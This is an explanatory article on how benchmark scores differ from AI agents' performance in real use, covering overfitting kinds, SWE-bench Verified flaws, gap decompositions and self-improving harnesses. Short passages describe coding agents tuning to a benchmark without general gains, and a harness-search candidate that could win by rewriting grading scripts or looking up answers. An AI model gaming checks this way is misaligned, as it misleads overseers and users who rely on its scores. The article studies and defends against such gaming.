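# Benchmark and target distributions: what happens when an agent is trained or tested on an approximation

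## Target distribution, benchmark distribution and the kinds of overfitting

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to test and score an artificial agent. Readers seldom care about those particular tasks. They take the score as evidence of how the agent will do on other tasks, usually the ones it will meet in use. The less the benchmark resembles those other tasks, the weaker the evidence. When developers tune an agent to the benchmark, they weaken the evidence further, because tuning can raise the score while making the agent worse at the tasks readers care about.

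A program that hovers a helicopter repeatedly reads the helicopter's position and speed and adjusts the controls. It scores higher the closer it keeps the helicopter to a fixed point. Engineers develop such a program in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The simulator has to include wind, because wind changes how the helicopter responds to the controls, but the engineers may know only roughly what winds blow where the helicopter will fly, so they have to choose a distribution themselves. The organisers of a 2008 competition drew the wind speed along each of two horizontal axes uniformly from −5 to 5 metres per second, which is a sensible choice, although real wind doesn't follow that distribution.

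The program is the *agent*, a system that acts in steps, observes the results and receives a score for the outcome. The *environment* is the task and the world the agent acts in, including its rules, tools and starting state. Hovering in a steady wind of 2 metres per second is a different environment from hovering in a steady wind of 4. The *target distribution* consists of the tasks and conditions that people want the score to represent, and how often each occurs. For the helicopter, these are the winds it will meet in use and how often each blows. The *benchmark distribution* consists of the tasks and conditions in the test, and the *training distribution* consists of those the agent learns from, again with their frequencies. All three can differ. For example, an engineer might train the controller mostly in calm air, test it in the competition's winds and then fly it on a coast that gets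 gales.

The *gap* is the agent's expected score on the benchmark distribution minus its expected score on the target distribution. With S for the score, B for the benchmark and T for the target:

gap = E_B[S] − E_T[S]

A positive gap means that the benchmark score overstates how well the agent will do in use. The gap can also be negative if the testers picked unusually bad weather. They can estimate the first term as precisely as they like by running more trials. The second term is harder to estimate because it requires the knowledge of real winds that they lacked when they built the test.

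### The designer and the evaluator

Much of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues modelled testing as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who runs it through a series of independent trials to estimate some statistic of its scores, typically the expected value. They assumed that the designer is self-interested and will submit whichever agent gets the best score, even if it performs badly everywhere else.

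Whiteson and colleagues thought that bias is mostly implicit and unintentional, and that researchers do not set out to misrepresent their algorithms. They nevertheless assumed a self-interested designer who would manipulate the test if possible, because a test that such a designer cannot manipulate spares honest designers from having to police themselves. With such a test, building a good agent and doing well on the test become nearly the same task.

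They use *evaluation overfitting* as the general term for when an algorithm performs well in the test but not on the target distribution. There are several kinds, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

### Data, environment and uncertainty overfitting

The most familiar kind of overfitting is *data overfitting*, in which someone trains a flexible model until it memorises the data but fails to predict well in the future. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, gave this traditional definition in a 2005 blog post, which KDnuggets republished in 2015 as *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them*. For example, a spam filter that has stored a thousand training emails word for word will sort all of them correctly but do little better than guessing on new ones. The standard remedy is to test on data held back from training.

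Whiteson and colleagues considered data overfitting a minor worry in reinforcement learning, since an evaluator with a simulator can generate fresh data for every test. Their argument does not apply to language models that developers train by reinforcement learning on a fixed list of problems. These models can overfit to their data, so a held-out test set should be useful, but it seems to reveal very little. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a benchmark's training problems gave nearly the same performance as training directly on its test problems. By the usual check, then, memorised data was not the problem. Yet the same training methods performed poorly when the researchers shifted the distribution of problems, varied the difficulty or posed counterfactual versions.

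A weakness like that points to *environment overfitting*, which means specialising an agent to the test environments at the expense of the others its designer meant it for. Fresh data does not protect against this, because it comes from the same environment as the old data.

The extreme case uses Mountain Car, an old exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers have long known the optimal policy (the best action in every situation), so a designer can submit a "learning algorithm" that plays this policy from the first attempt and never changes it. No real learner can beat it. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that if this test were valid, we would have to call this algorithm an excellent learning method, even though it cannot learn and would fail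 on almost any other task.

Nobody submits that agent, but the everyday version is harder to see. A designer has to choose a learning rate, a way to represent the situation, starting values and so on, and with a simulator can try as many combinations as time allows. Each attempt teaches the designer a little more about the test environment. By the end, the agent may have hardly anything left to learn, and a good score reflects what the designer knew. According to Whiteson and colleagues, supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, has some natural protection against this because data is scarce, so the designer is never sure which distribution it came from and has to hedge.

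An agent can overfit to many things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions map layouts, traffic patterns, the way users arrive, benchmark-specific rewards and even bugs in the simulator. The designer in the 2011 model can now also be a coding agent, and Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes a fairly self-interested case. Coding agents worked against a fairly comprehensive suite of speed tests for regular-expression engines, the programs that search text for patterns. They easily got a high score without producing software that was fast in general. Once Luu told the model that its work would be judged on a held-out set of benchmarks, more of the speed carried over, but the result was still about 2.4 times slower on that set than the leading general-purpose engine.

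The idea of environment overfitting goes back to a dispute over bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible. Emanuel Falkenauer had proposed five open benchmark problems. In *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems* (1998), Gent solved all five by hand or with very simple methods, and complained that benchmark problems should be hard. Falkenauer replied in "On method overfitting" (1998) that concentrating on a particular set of benchmark problems easily leads to publications of limited use for solving practical ones. The abstract of Gent's rejoinder, *A Response to "On method overfitting"* (1999), is one sentence: "If special-purpose methods can be overfitted to benchmarks, so can general methods." Gent was right, and the point matters for current AI systems, whose generality is sometimes offered as a reason not to worry about overfitting.

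The 2009 paper on generalized domains, which its authors presented at a workshop on evaluation methods, brought Falkenauer's term into reinforcement learning and proposed a fix. By 2011 the authors were calling the fix a *generalized environment*. It is a set of environments together with a probability for each:

G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩

where Θ is the set and μ the probability distribution over it. For every trial the evaluator draws a new environment θ from Θ according to μ. In the helicopter case each θ is a different wind. The designer can practise on as many winds as he or she likes and still will not know which one comes up next, so the agent has to work out the wind while flying. The evaluator, for their part, has to write down which environments count and how much each one counts, a decision that a test on a single environment leaves unspoken.

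This deals with Mountain Car but leaves open where μ comes from. The 2009 paper took the distribution as given and required the agent to perform robustly on it, not to cope with an arbitrary unknown one. Two years later, the same four authors wrote that the target distribution is often not known exactly, and that G only approximates it. A designer who knows G can then build an agent that does well on G and badly on the true target. They named this *uncertainty overfitting* and suggested countering it by hiding G from designers or by testing across several candidate versions of G.

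Suppose the published test has light wind in 90% of trials and strong wind in 10%, while at the real site strong wind blows 40% of the time. One team tunes its controller to the published winds, and another builds a more cautious controller.

| Controller | Score in light wind | Score in strong wind | Benchmark average | Target average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 95 | 20 | 87.5 | 65 | 22.5 |
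| Cautious | 85 | 75 | 84 | 81 | 3 |

The tuned controller does better on the benchmark but worse in the field. Neither of the earlier kinds of overfitting explains this, because every trial uses fresh data and the wind varies from trial to trial. Tuning added 10 points in light wind and removed 55 in strong wind, which improves the overall result at the benchmark's wind frequencies but makes it much worse at the target's.

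The cautious controller also has a gap between its benchmark and target scores, although nobody tuned it, because the real site is windier than the test. So a gap alone does not prove overfitting. To prove it, one has to show that somebody made a change that raised the benchmark score but lowered the target score.

### Fitting a narrow target

Whiteson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of specialisation, defined so that the first is always desirable and the second never is. *Fitting* means customising an agent to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it. *Overfitting* means customising it to the evaluation setting at the expense of the target distribution.

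A target can therefore be as narrow as its owner likes. The 2009 paper's examples range from all finite Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps) to helicopter control under specific conditions with different wind settings. If a company flies one type of helicopter at one site, it doesn't matter that its controller would crash every other type. Specialising may even be the only way to improve. The "No Free Lunch" theorems state, roughly, that no algorithm beats the rest when averaged over every possible problem, so where they apply, better performance on some problems means worse performance on others. But if the target contains exactly one known environment, the agent has nothing to learn, and the designer might as well compute the best plan in advance.

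Nobody can therefore tell whether an agent is overfit by examining the agent alone. The tuned controller in the table would be well fitted to a sheltered valley where strong wind blows one day in ten, but the same program would be overfit on the coast. A developer whose agent fails in use can always claim afterwards that the failures lay outside the target, so the distinction is only useful if somebody states the target before the test.

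### Tasks, conditions and grading

The helicopter example is simple because only the wind varies. For agents that do paid work, a benchmark can differ from its target in the tasks, the conditions under which the agent attempts them, and the grading.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem gives an AI model the code of one of twelve open-source Python projects and a written report of an issue in it. The model has to change the code to fix the issue, and automatic tests hidden from the model check whether the change works.

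The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The benchmark's annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of the problems. Engineers also spend much of their week on other work, such as designing new features or making sense of vague requests. The benchmark is a decent match for a target of small fixes in well-known Python projects, but people have tended to quote the score as if the target were software engineering as a whole.

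Conditions include everything surrounding the task, such as the tools, the users and, most importantly, the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, context and step limits during a test. Brand and Denain measured 33% for the model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own harness, while its developer had reported 57.6% with a different one. Each score reflects the model and harness together, and the customer may be using neither harness. The people who assembled the benchmark also kept only clearly written issue reports with a well-defined solution, but real users' requests aren't filtered this way.

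Grading is the least visible of the three. The *grader* is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Automatic tests can pass a fix that breaks something they do not check, or reject a fix that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue report, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%, without counting any faults in the other 362, which have not been audited. Brand and Denain had put the error rate at 5 to 10% the year before, and that estimate now looks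 too low.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score, partly because of problems with the tests and partly because of *contamination*, which means that test tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI later reported that frontier models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks in eight months.

Differences in tasks, conditions and grading can bias a benchmark score in opposite directions. Easy, familiar tasks raise the score above what the model would achieve in an unfamiliar codebase, while tests that reject correct work lower it. A benchmark score can therefore be close to the target score because two large errors cancel, and fixing only one of them would move the scores apart.

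## How a difference in tasks becomes a difference in score

In this invented example, a company wants to hand some of its software work to an AI agent. The work comes in three types: clearly reported bugs, new features, and vague requests such as "the export page feels slow". Most tasks in the public benchmark are clearly reported bugs, but half of the company's requests are vague.

| Task type | Agent's success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of target |
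|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bugs | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| New features | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Vague requests | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The benchmark score is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.78. The same sum with the company's shares is 0.51. The agent's success rate for each type of task (bugs, features and vague requests) is the same at the company as on the benchmark, so the 27-point gap arises because the benchmark has a larger share of the types the agent is good at.

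### The mix of types and the tasks within a type

A company's own bugs will usually differ from a benchmark's, so in practice the success rates differ as well as the shares. Let b and t be a type's share of the benchmark and of the target, s the agent's success rate on benchmark tasks of that type, and u its success rate on target tasks of that type. Adding up over the types gives

gap = Σ (b − t) · s + Σ t · (s − u)

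The first sum is the *mix part* of the gap, which arises because the types occur in different proportions. The second is the *within-type part*, which arises because tasks of the same type are harder or easier in use than in the benchmark. Suppose the agent scores only 80%, 50% and 25% on the three types of task at the company. The target score falls to 43.5% and the gap grows to 34.5 points, of which 27 come from the mix part and 7.5 from the within-type part.

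These two numbers depend on the convention of applying the benchmark's success rates to the difference in mix. Applying the company's success rates instead would give 25 points for mix and 9.5 for within-type differences. The total is the same either way, but anyone who reports the parts should say which rates they used.

The sizes of the mix and within-type parts also depend on how the company divides tasks into types. If it had used a single type, "software tasks", the mix part would be zero and the whole gap would be within-type. If it had divided vague requests into complaints about speed and complaints about layout, some of the within-type part might have moved into the mix part. There is no correct list of types, but the most useful one groups tasks on which the agent does about equally well.

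Separating the two parts of the score difference is useful because the company has to handle them differently. It can remove the part due to the mix of task types just by counting its own tasks of each type and reweighting the benchmark's results to match. To measure the part due to differences within each type, it has to run the agent on its own tasks, which costs much more.

### Total variation distance

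*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are, and it limits how large the mix part can get. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

TV(B, T) = ½ Σ |b − t| = ½ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5

This is the fraction of the benchmark that someone would have to replace to give it the target's mix. In every 100 benchmark tasks, they would replace 50 clear bugs with 10 new features and 40 vague requests. The agent's chance of success is 30 percentage points lower on a new feature than on a clear bug, and 60 points lower on a vague request. It would therefore solve 10 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.6 = 27 fewer tasks per 100, which is the gap in score.

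No replacement can cost more than the difference between the agent's best and worst types, its *spread*, which is 0.6 here. That gives a bound:

|mix part| ≤ TV(B, T) × spread = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The bound is close to the true gap of 0.27 because most of the replacements swap the agent's best type of task for its worst. It can be much looser for other agents, such as one that succeeds on 60% of bugs, 90% of features and 30% of vague requests. The distance and the spread are the same, so the bound is still 30 points, but this agent scores 63% on the benchmark and 54% on the target, a gap of 9 points. The bound also doesn't show which score is higher. If an agent were best at vague requests, its benchmark score would be lower than its target score.

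The bound is sometimes too loose to use. If nobody has measured the success rates by type, the only safe value for the spread is 1, and the bound rises to 50 points. A single rare type on which the agent always fails can push the spread close to 1. The distance is also informative only when measured over types. A benchmark's 500 tasks probably include none of the tasks that the company's staff will bring next month, so over individual tasks the distance is 1 and the bound equals the spread.

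### Weak spots in the wrong places

An agent's benchmark score overstates its target score when the agent fails more often on the types of task that the benchmark has too few of, and a covariance measures this gap exactly. An agent's *loss* on a type is its failure rate, which here is 0.1 for clear bugs, 0.4 for features and 0.7 for vague requests. The ratio of a type's target frequency to its benchmark frequency is r = t/b, which is about 0.29, 1.5 and 5 for the same three types.

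Multiplying b by r gives t, so the average loss on the target equals the benchmark average of r × loss. The benchmark average of r on its own is 1, because the target's shares add up to 1. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and so, when there is no within-type difference,

E_T[loss] − E_B[loss] = E_B[r · loss] − E_B[r] · E_B[loss] = Cov_B(r, loss)

In the example that is 0.49 − 1 × 0.22 = 0.27.

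This identity is exact, but it holds only if every type in the target appears in the benchmark. If the benchmark had no vague requests, r would be undefined for them, and the benchmark would not measure how the agent handles half of the company's work.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Here the standard deviations are 1.42 for r and 0.20 for loss, and the correlation is 0.96, close to the worst possible value of 1. If the correlation were zero, the gap would also be zero, even with the benchmark just as far from the target.

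Gans (2026) reaches this condition from economics in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. "Jagged" means that a system is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. Gans finds that loss in deployment exceeds loss on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation most often uses the system for are those the system handles worst. He calls this an exposure effect.

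"Uses most" has to mean most relative to the benchmark. Suppose the company's mix were 50% clear bugs, 30% features and 20% vague requests. Its most common tasks would be the ones the agent handles best, but the agent's score would drop from 78% to 69% because vague requests would be twice as common as in the benchmark.

The exposure effect matters for several decisions that Gans says people usually study separately: when to roll out a system, whether to audit one's own tasks before committing, when to check outputs afterwards, and where to spend money on reliability. The example illustrates the last of these. A 10-point improvement on vague requests raises the benchmark score by 1 point and the company's by 5, while a 10-point improvement on clear bugs raises the benchmark score by 7 points and the company's by 2. A vendor who competes on the benchmark will therefore work on the bugs. Gans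 wants providers to publish results by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

### A model of jaggedness

A benchmark can be too optimistic even if it isn't badly designed and no agent has been tuned to it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) derives this from a few assumptions. Tasks are points on a line. The correct answer changes along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which neighbouring tasks have similar answers but small steps can still matter. The AI knows the correct answer at points scattered at random with average density λ (a Poisson process). It interpolates between known points, which is the best it can do. Users' tasks arrive uniformly along the line, and users cannot see how close their tasks are to a known point.

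A span is the stretch between two neighbouring known points. Under these assumptions, the AI's expected squared error, averaged over a span of length X, is X/6. The average span has length 1/λ, so a benchmark that tests every span equally often gives an average error of 1/(6λ). But a user's task is more likely to fall in a long span than a short one, because long spans take up more of the line. The span containing a user's task has an average length of 2/λ, so the user's average error is 1/(3λ), twice the benchmark's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

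Gans gives the example of a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If their safety limit is 6 metres, they would wrongly conclude from the engineer's average that the bridge is safe.

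The covariance formula applies here too. The engineer gives short and long spans a weight of 0.5 each, and the walker gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so r is 0.4 for short spans and 1.6 for long ones. The covariance between r and length is 6.8 − 5 = 1.8 metres.

In general, the user's error is 1 + CV² times the benchmark's, where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. Poisson spacing has a CV of 1, so the user's error is twice the benchmark's. Perfectly even spacing has a CV of 0, so the two errors are equal. Adding known points at random shortens the average span but doesn't change CV, so the ratio of the errors stays the same. Gans sees this as one reason why headline scores can improve while users keep running into surprising failures.

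It matters a great deal where a developer adds knowledge, though. An extra pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer who looks only at that number has no reason to prefer the pylon that helps the walker more.

The weakest assumption in Gans's model is that benchmarks test every span equally often. Gans thinks real benchmarks are often close to this, but the people who write them do not know where a model's known points are. If they drew tasks the way users do, there would be no penalty, and if they sought out hard problems, the benchmark would understate reliability. Gans's model explains well how a benchmark can overstate reliability, but it doesn't justify halving a real benchmark's reliability figure.

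Users may also learn to avoid the long spans. In the software example, staff who find that the agent is bad at vague requests may stop delegating them. The agent then gets only bugs and features, in a ratio of 2 to 3, and succeeds on 72% of them. But it now does only half of the work, so Gans recommends reporting how much work users delegate alongside how well the agent does it.

### Tuning and selection

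Suppose the vendor does work on the bugs, and the agent's success rates change from 90%, 60% and 30% to 98%, 55% and 20%. Its benchmark score rises from 78% to 81.6% while its target score falls from 51% to 46.1%, so the gap grows from 27 to 35.5 points. This is uncertainty overfitting, which also occurred with the tuned helicopter controller.

A developer who looks only at the benchmark would accept this trade and much worse ones. Clear bugs are seven times as common as vague requests in the benchmark, so gaining 1 point on bugs raises the overall score even if the agent loses 6 points on vague requests. In the company's work, vague requests are two and a half times as common as bugs, so the same trade would make the agent clearly worse overall.

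The gap can also grow without any harm. If the vendor raised bug fixing to 98% and changed nothing else, the benchmark score would be 83.6% and the target score 52.6%. The gap would be 31 points, 4 more than before, but the company would have a slightly better agent.

Developers also tune by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a team has 100 candidate agents whose benchmark scores vary for two reasons. Real skill, which helps equally on the benchmark and the target, has a standard deviation of 3 points. Benchmark-only advantage, such as a prompt that happens to suit the benchmark's format, has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

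The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner beats the average candidate by about 12.5 points on the benchmark. Real skill accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the variance in scores, and the same share of the winner's lead carries over to the target. That is about 4.5 points, and the other 8 exist only on the benchmark. The proportion stays the same with more candidates, so the best of 1,000 would lead by about 16 points, of which 6 would carry over.

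As with environment overfitting, more trials on the same benchmark won't reveal the problem. The team would need different tasks to find out.

Selection is still useful in this example, but less than the scores suggest. It becomes harmful when candidates gain their benchmark-only advantage by losing real skill. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of −0.8 between that advantage and real skill, the winner would score about 6 points above the average candidate on the benchmark but about 0.6 points below the average candidate on the target.

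Normal distributions also leave out a single very large shortcut. Suppose one of the 100 candidates has found a way to look up the answers, which adds 30 points to its benchmark score and nothing elsewhere. It will almost always win, but its real skill will on average be no better than anyone else's, so practically none of its lead will carry over.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes how software that searches for better harnesses amplifies any shortcut the test environment leaves open, because it keeps whichever candidate has the highest validation score. If the agent can write to the grading scripts, a candidate can get the highest score by rewriting them. The paper recommends removing the code's version history and network access from the test environment and grading candidates on held-out tests.

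### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents now carry out this search on themselves. The language model stays fixed, while the agent studies its own failures and proposes changes to its prompts, tools and code. If a change passes validation, the agent keeps it for all later tasks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, set out when it is safe to accept such a change. They define the quantity that matters as the agent's expected reward over the tasks that users bring:

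J_user(A) = average reward of agent A over the user-task distribution

A change is an improvement only if it raises J_user. A team with a fixed test suite measures something else. Cai and colleagues describe a suite with two groups of tasks, "failure" tasks and "retained" tasks, the latter standing for work that the agent could already do:

J_ev(A) = w · (average reward on failure tasks) + (1 − w) · (average reward on retained tasks)

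The designer chooses w, the fraction of the suite made up of failure tasks. For an agent of this kind, J_ev minus J_user is the gap between evaluation and deployment. A designer can create this gap without noticing, because it is natural to collect failures when trying to fix them.

The company's agent fails on 49% of the tasks it gets in use. For simplicity, we assume that it either always or never solves a given task. It proposes a change to its harness that would let it solve 20% of the tasks it used to fail, but would also make it fail 25% of those it used to solve. In a suite where 80% of the tasks are ones the agent used to fail, the score rises from 20% to 31%, and the change looks excellent. In use, the success rate falls from 51% to about 48%. The change would raise the score on any suite where more than about 56% of the tasks are ones the agent used to fail.

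To prevent this, Cai and colleagues require the gain on failed tasks to outweigh the largest possible loss on the others. Let Z be the failure rate in use and δ a limit on the average size of the change, in either direction, on tasks the agent used to solve. If the gain on failed tasks, multiplied by Z, exceeds (1 − Z) · δ, J_user must go up. The company's change does not meet this condition, since 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098 is less than 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.128.

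This condition also becomes too loose to use when the agent is already good, because it counts the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss, even if the candidate caused none. With δ at 5 points, the basic validation rule cannot approve any further change once the agent succeeds on about 95% of tasks, and measurement error lowers that ceiling. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which uses evidence of each candidate's actual losses and can approve improvements beyond the ceiling.

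Both Z and the gains must come from the tasks users bring, so the guarantee depends on a validation set sampled from real use. A team with such a sample has already solved most of the problem of approximating the target. The sample also becomes less representative as users' tasks change, so Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated total variation distance from the improvement they can guarantee. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that reliable deployment needs continual validation as tasks and graders change.

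### Small errors in long tasks

Mistakes on live systems are expensive, so testers often run long tasks in a simulation, where tiny inaccuracies can add up to a large within-type gap. Suppose the company measured the agent's 30% success rate on vague requests in a simulated copy of its systems, and each request takes 50 steps. Suppose also that the simulator is very accurate, so that in every situation and for every action the agent might take, its distribution of results is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the real system's.

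Imagine the simulated and the real run side by side, with the agent making the same random choices in both. At each step it is possible to pair the two systems so that they return the same result with probability at least 99%. As long as the results match, the agent sees the same things and does the same things. The two runs therefore stay identical for all 50 steps with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and identical runs succeed or fail together. Only the remaining 39.5% of runs can end differently. With ε for the error per step and n for the number of steps,

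|difference in success rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

A difference this large can occur. Suppose a task takes 50 clicks, and a simulated website accepts every click while the real one drops 1% of them. If the agent can never recover from a dropped click, an agent that always succeeds in the simulation will succeed in about 60.5% of real runs. But if it notices nine out of ten dropped clicks and clicks again, only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and it succeeds in about 95% of real runs. The bound is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the agent can recover.

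The company can conclude from the bound only that its real success rate on vague requests is between 0 and 69.5%. Since those requests are half of its work, its overall success rate could be between 36% and about 71%, which is too wide a range to base a decision on. Over 500 steps, the bound reaches 99 points and rules out almost nothing. It would stay under 5 points at that length only if the simulator's error were about 0.01% per step or less.

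Irrelevant details can make the bound useless too. If every page in the simulator shows a different timestamp from the real page, the results never match exactly, so the error per step is 1 even if the agent ignores timestamps.

A more dangerous mistake is to use the bound where it doesn't apply. The bound requires an error of at most 1% in every situation the agent can reach, but an engineer who compares the simulator with recorded sessions usually learns only the average error over those sessions. An agent that behaves differently from whoever made the recordings may spend most of its time in situations where the simulator's error is much larger than that average.

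## Describing the target distribution and comparing a benchmark with it

Comparing a benchmark with its target distribution requires a written description of the target. The software company's target was 20% clear bugs, 30% new features and 50% vague requests. Writing a description like this takes four decisions, each of which can change the score.

The company must first decide whose tasks to count. It could include every request its engineers receive, or only those from staff who already use the agent. These staff have probably stopped giving the agent the jobs it fails at, so a target based on their requests would make the agent look better than it would if everyone had to use it.

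The company next has to choose a period of past records to represent next year's tasks. A single month might fall just before a release, when almost every task involves a bug. Two years of records would even this out, but many of the tasks would concern a product that the company has since rewritten.

The company also has to choose a unit. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours of work and any other request takes two. Suppose also that a vague request is worth four times as much as any other, because it tends to come from a customer who is about to leave. The same 100 requests then give three different targets, depending on whether the company measures them by number, hours of work or value.

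| Counted by | Clear bugs | New features | Vague requests | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20% | 30% | 50% | 51% |
| Hours of work | 9% | 68% | 23% | 56% |
| Value | 8% | 12% | 80% | 38% |

The agent and the work are the same in every row. Counting requests suits a manager who wants to know how often staff will have to redo the agent's work, while counting hours suits one who wants to know how much time it could save. The hours figure also relies on the optimistic assumption that the agent does as well on long features as on short ones.

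The last decision concerns conditions: which tools the agent has, which files it can see, how long users will wait, and whether they will answer a question. If the company lists only tasks, it leaves these conditions to whoever builds the benchmark.

People have described target distributions in very different ways. Engineers list conditions and their ranges, theorists have tried to derive weights from a general principle, and researchers with access to records count what people do.

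### Operational profiles and design domains

Software reliability engineers use an *operational profile*, which lists the operations users perform on a program and the probability of each. For a cash machine, it might be 70% withdrawals, 25% balance checks and 5% deposits. Testers draw test cases in these proportions, so the failure rate they measure estimates the one customers will see.

Companies that build self-driving cars use an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself. It might cover driving at up to 100 km/h on motorways without snow. In the notation for a generalized environment, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, a design domain gives Θ, the set of conditions, but not μ, how often each one occurs. A company could therefore test its car only on dry afternoons and still stay within a design domain that includes rain at night. An operational profile also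 specifies how often each condition occurs.

Anyone can use such a description to check whether a situation belongs to the target. But people tend to describe conditions one at a time and then treat them as independent. If rain, darkness and heavy traffic each occur on 10% of drives and are assumed to be independent, all three should occur together on only 0.1% of drives. On a road where it rains mostly on winter evenings, when it is dark and traffic is heavy, the true figure could be several per cent, and those may be the drives on which the car does worst.

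The helicopter competition's winds have a similar small oddity. The organisers drew the speed along each axis separately, up to 5 metres per second, so the total wind exceeded 5 metres per second in about 21% of draws (1 − π/4), but never when it blew straight along an axis.

Ranges work well for wind and rain, which are measured in numbers, but badly for office work, because there is no numerical scale from a clear bug report to a vague one such as "the export page feels slow".

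### Legg and Hutter's universal weighting

Another approach is to give up on any particular target and count every environment there could be. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this to define machine intelligence, which they describe informally as an ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as the total reward it pays never exceeds 1. The score of an agent π is

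Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (Here μ stands for a single environment, not a distribution over them.)

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations, and argue that an agent that reasons this way should score well on average.

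The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. An environment with elaborate rules that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

No program can compute K, so Υ defines intelligence but isn't a practical test. The more serious objection is that K depends on a *reference machine*, in effect the programming language used to write the shortest program. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. That is harmless for many uses of K, but here K is an exponent in each environment's weight, so a ten-bit change in K changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

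Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly a mismatch can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They built an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, then chose a weighting that gives this environment almost all the weight. If the environment gets 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, some weighting brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

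These weightings are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has found a good way to rule them out. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some accepted one still leaves someone to choose the accepted one. A short translator in one direction isn't much protection anyway. In one of the constructions, the rigged machine can run programs for the ordinary machine with only about seven extra bits when the margin is 0.01. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to use the machine with the fewest states. That might settle the choice, but there is no reason to think that the smallest machine gives the most weight to the tasks people care about.

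The problem also arises in practice. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses the term "weighted intelligence measure" for any score of the form Σ w · V with non-negative weights. An ordinary benchmark average is one such score. A benchmark of 500 tasks gives each of them a weight of 1/500 and every other task a weight of zero. No one has yet derived a neutral set of weights mathematically, so people have to choose weights based on what they want to know.

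### Benchmarks compared with US employment

Labour statistics are the natural records to use for estimating how much of the economy's work agents could do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. They took the number of workers and the median pay in each occupation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

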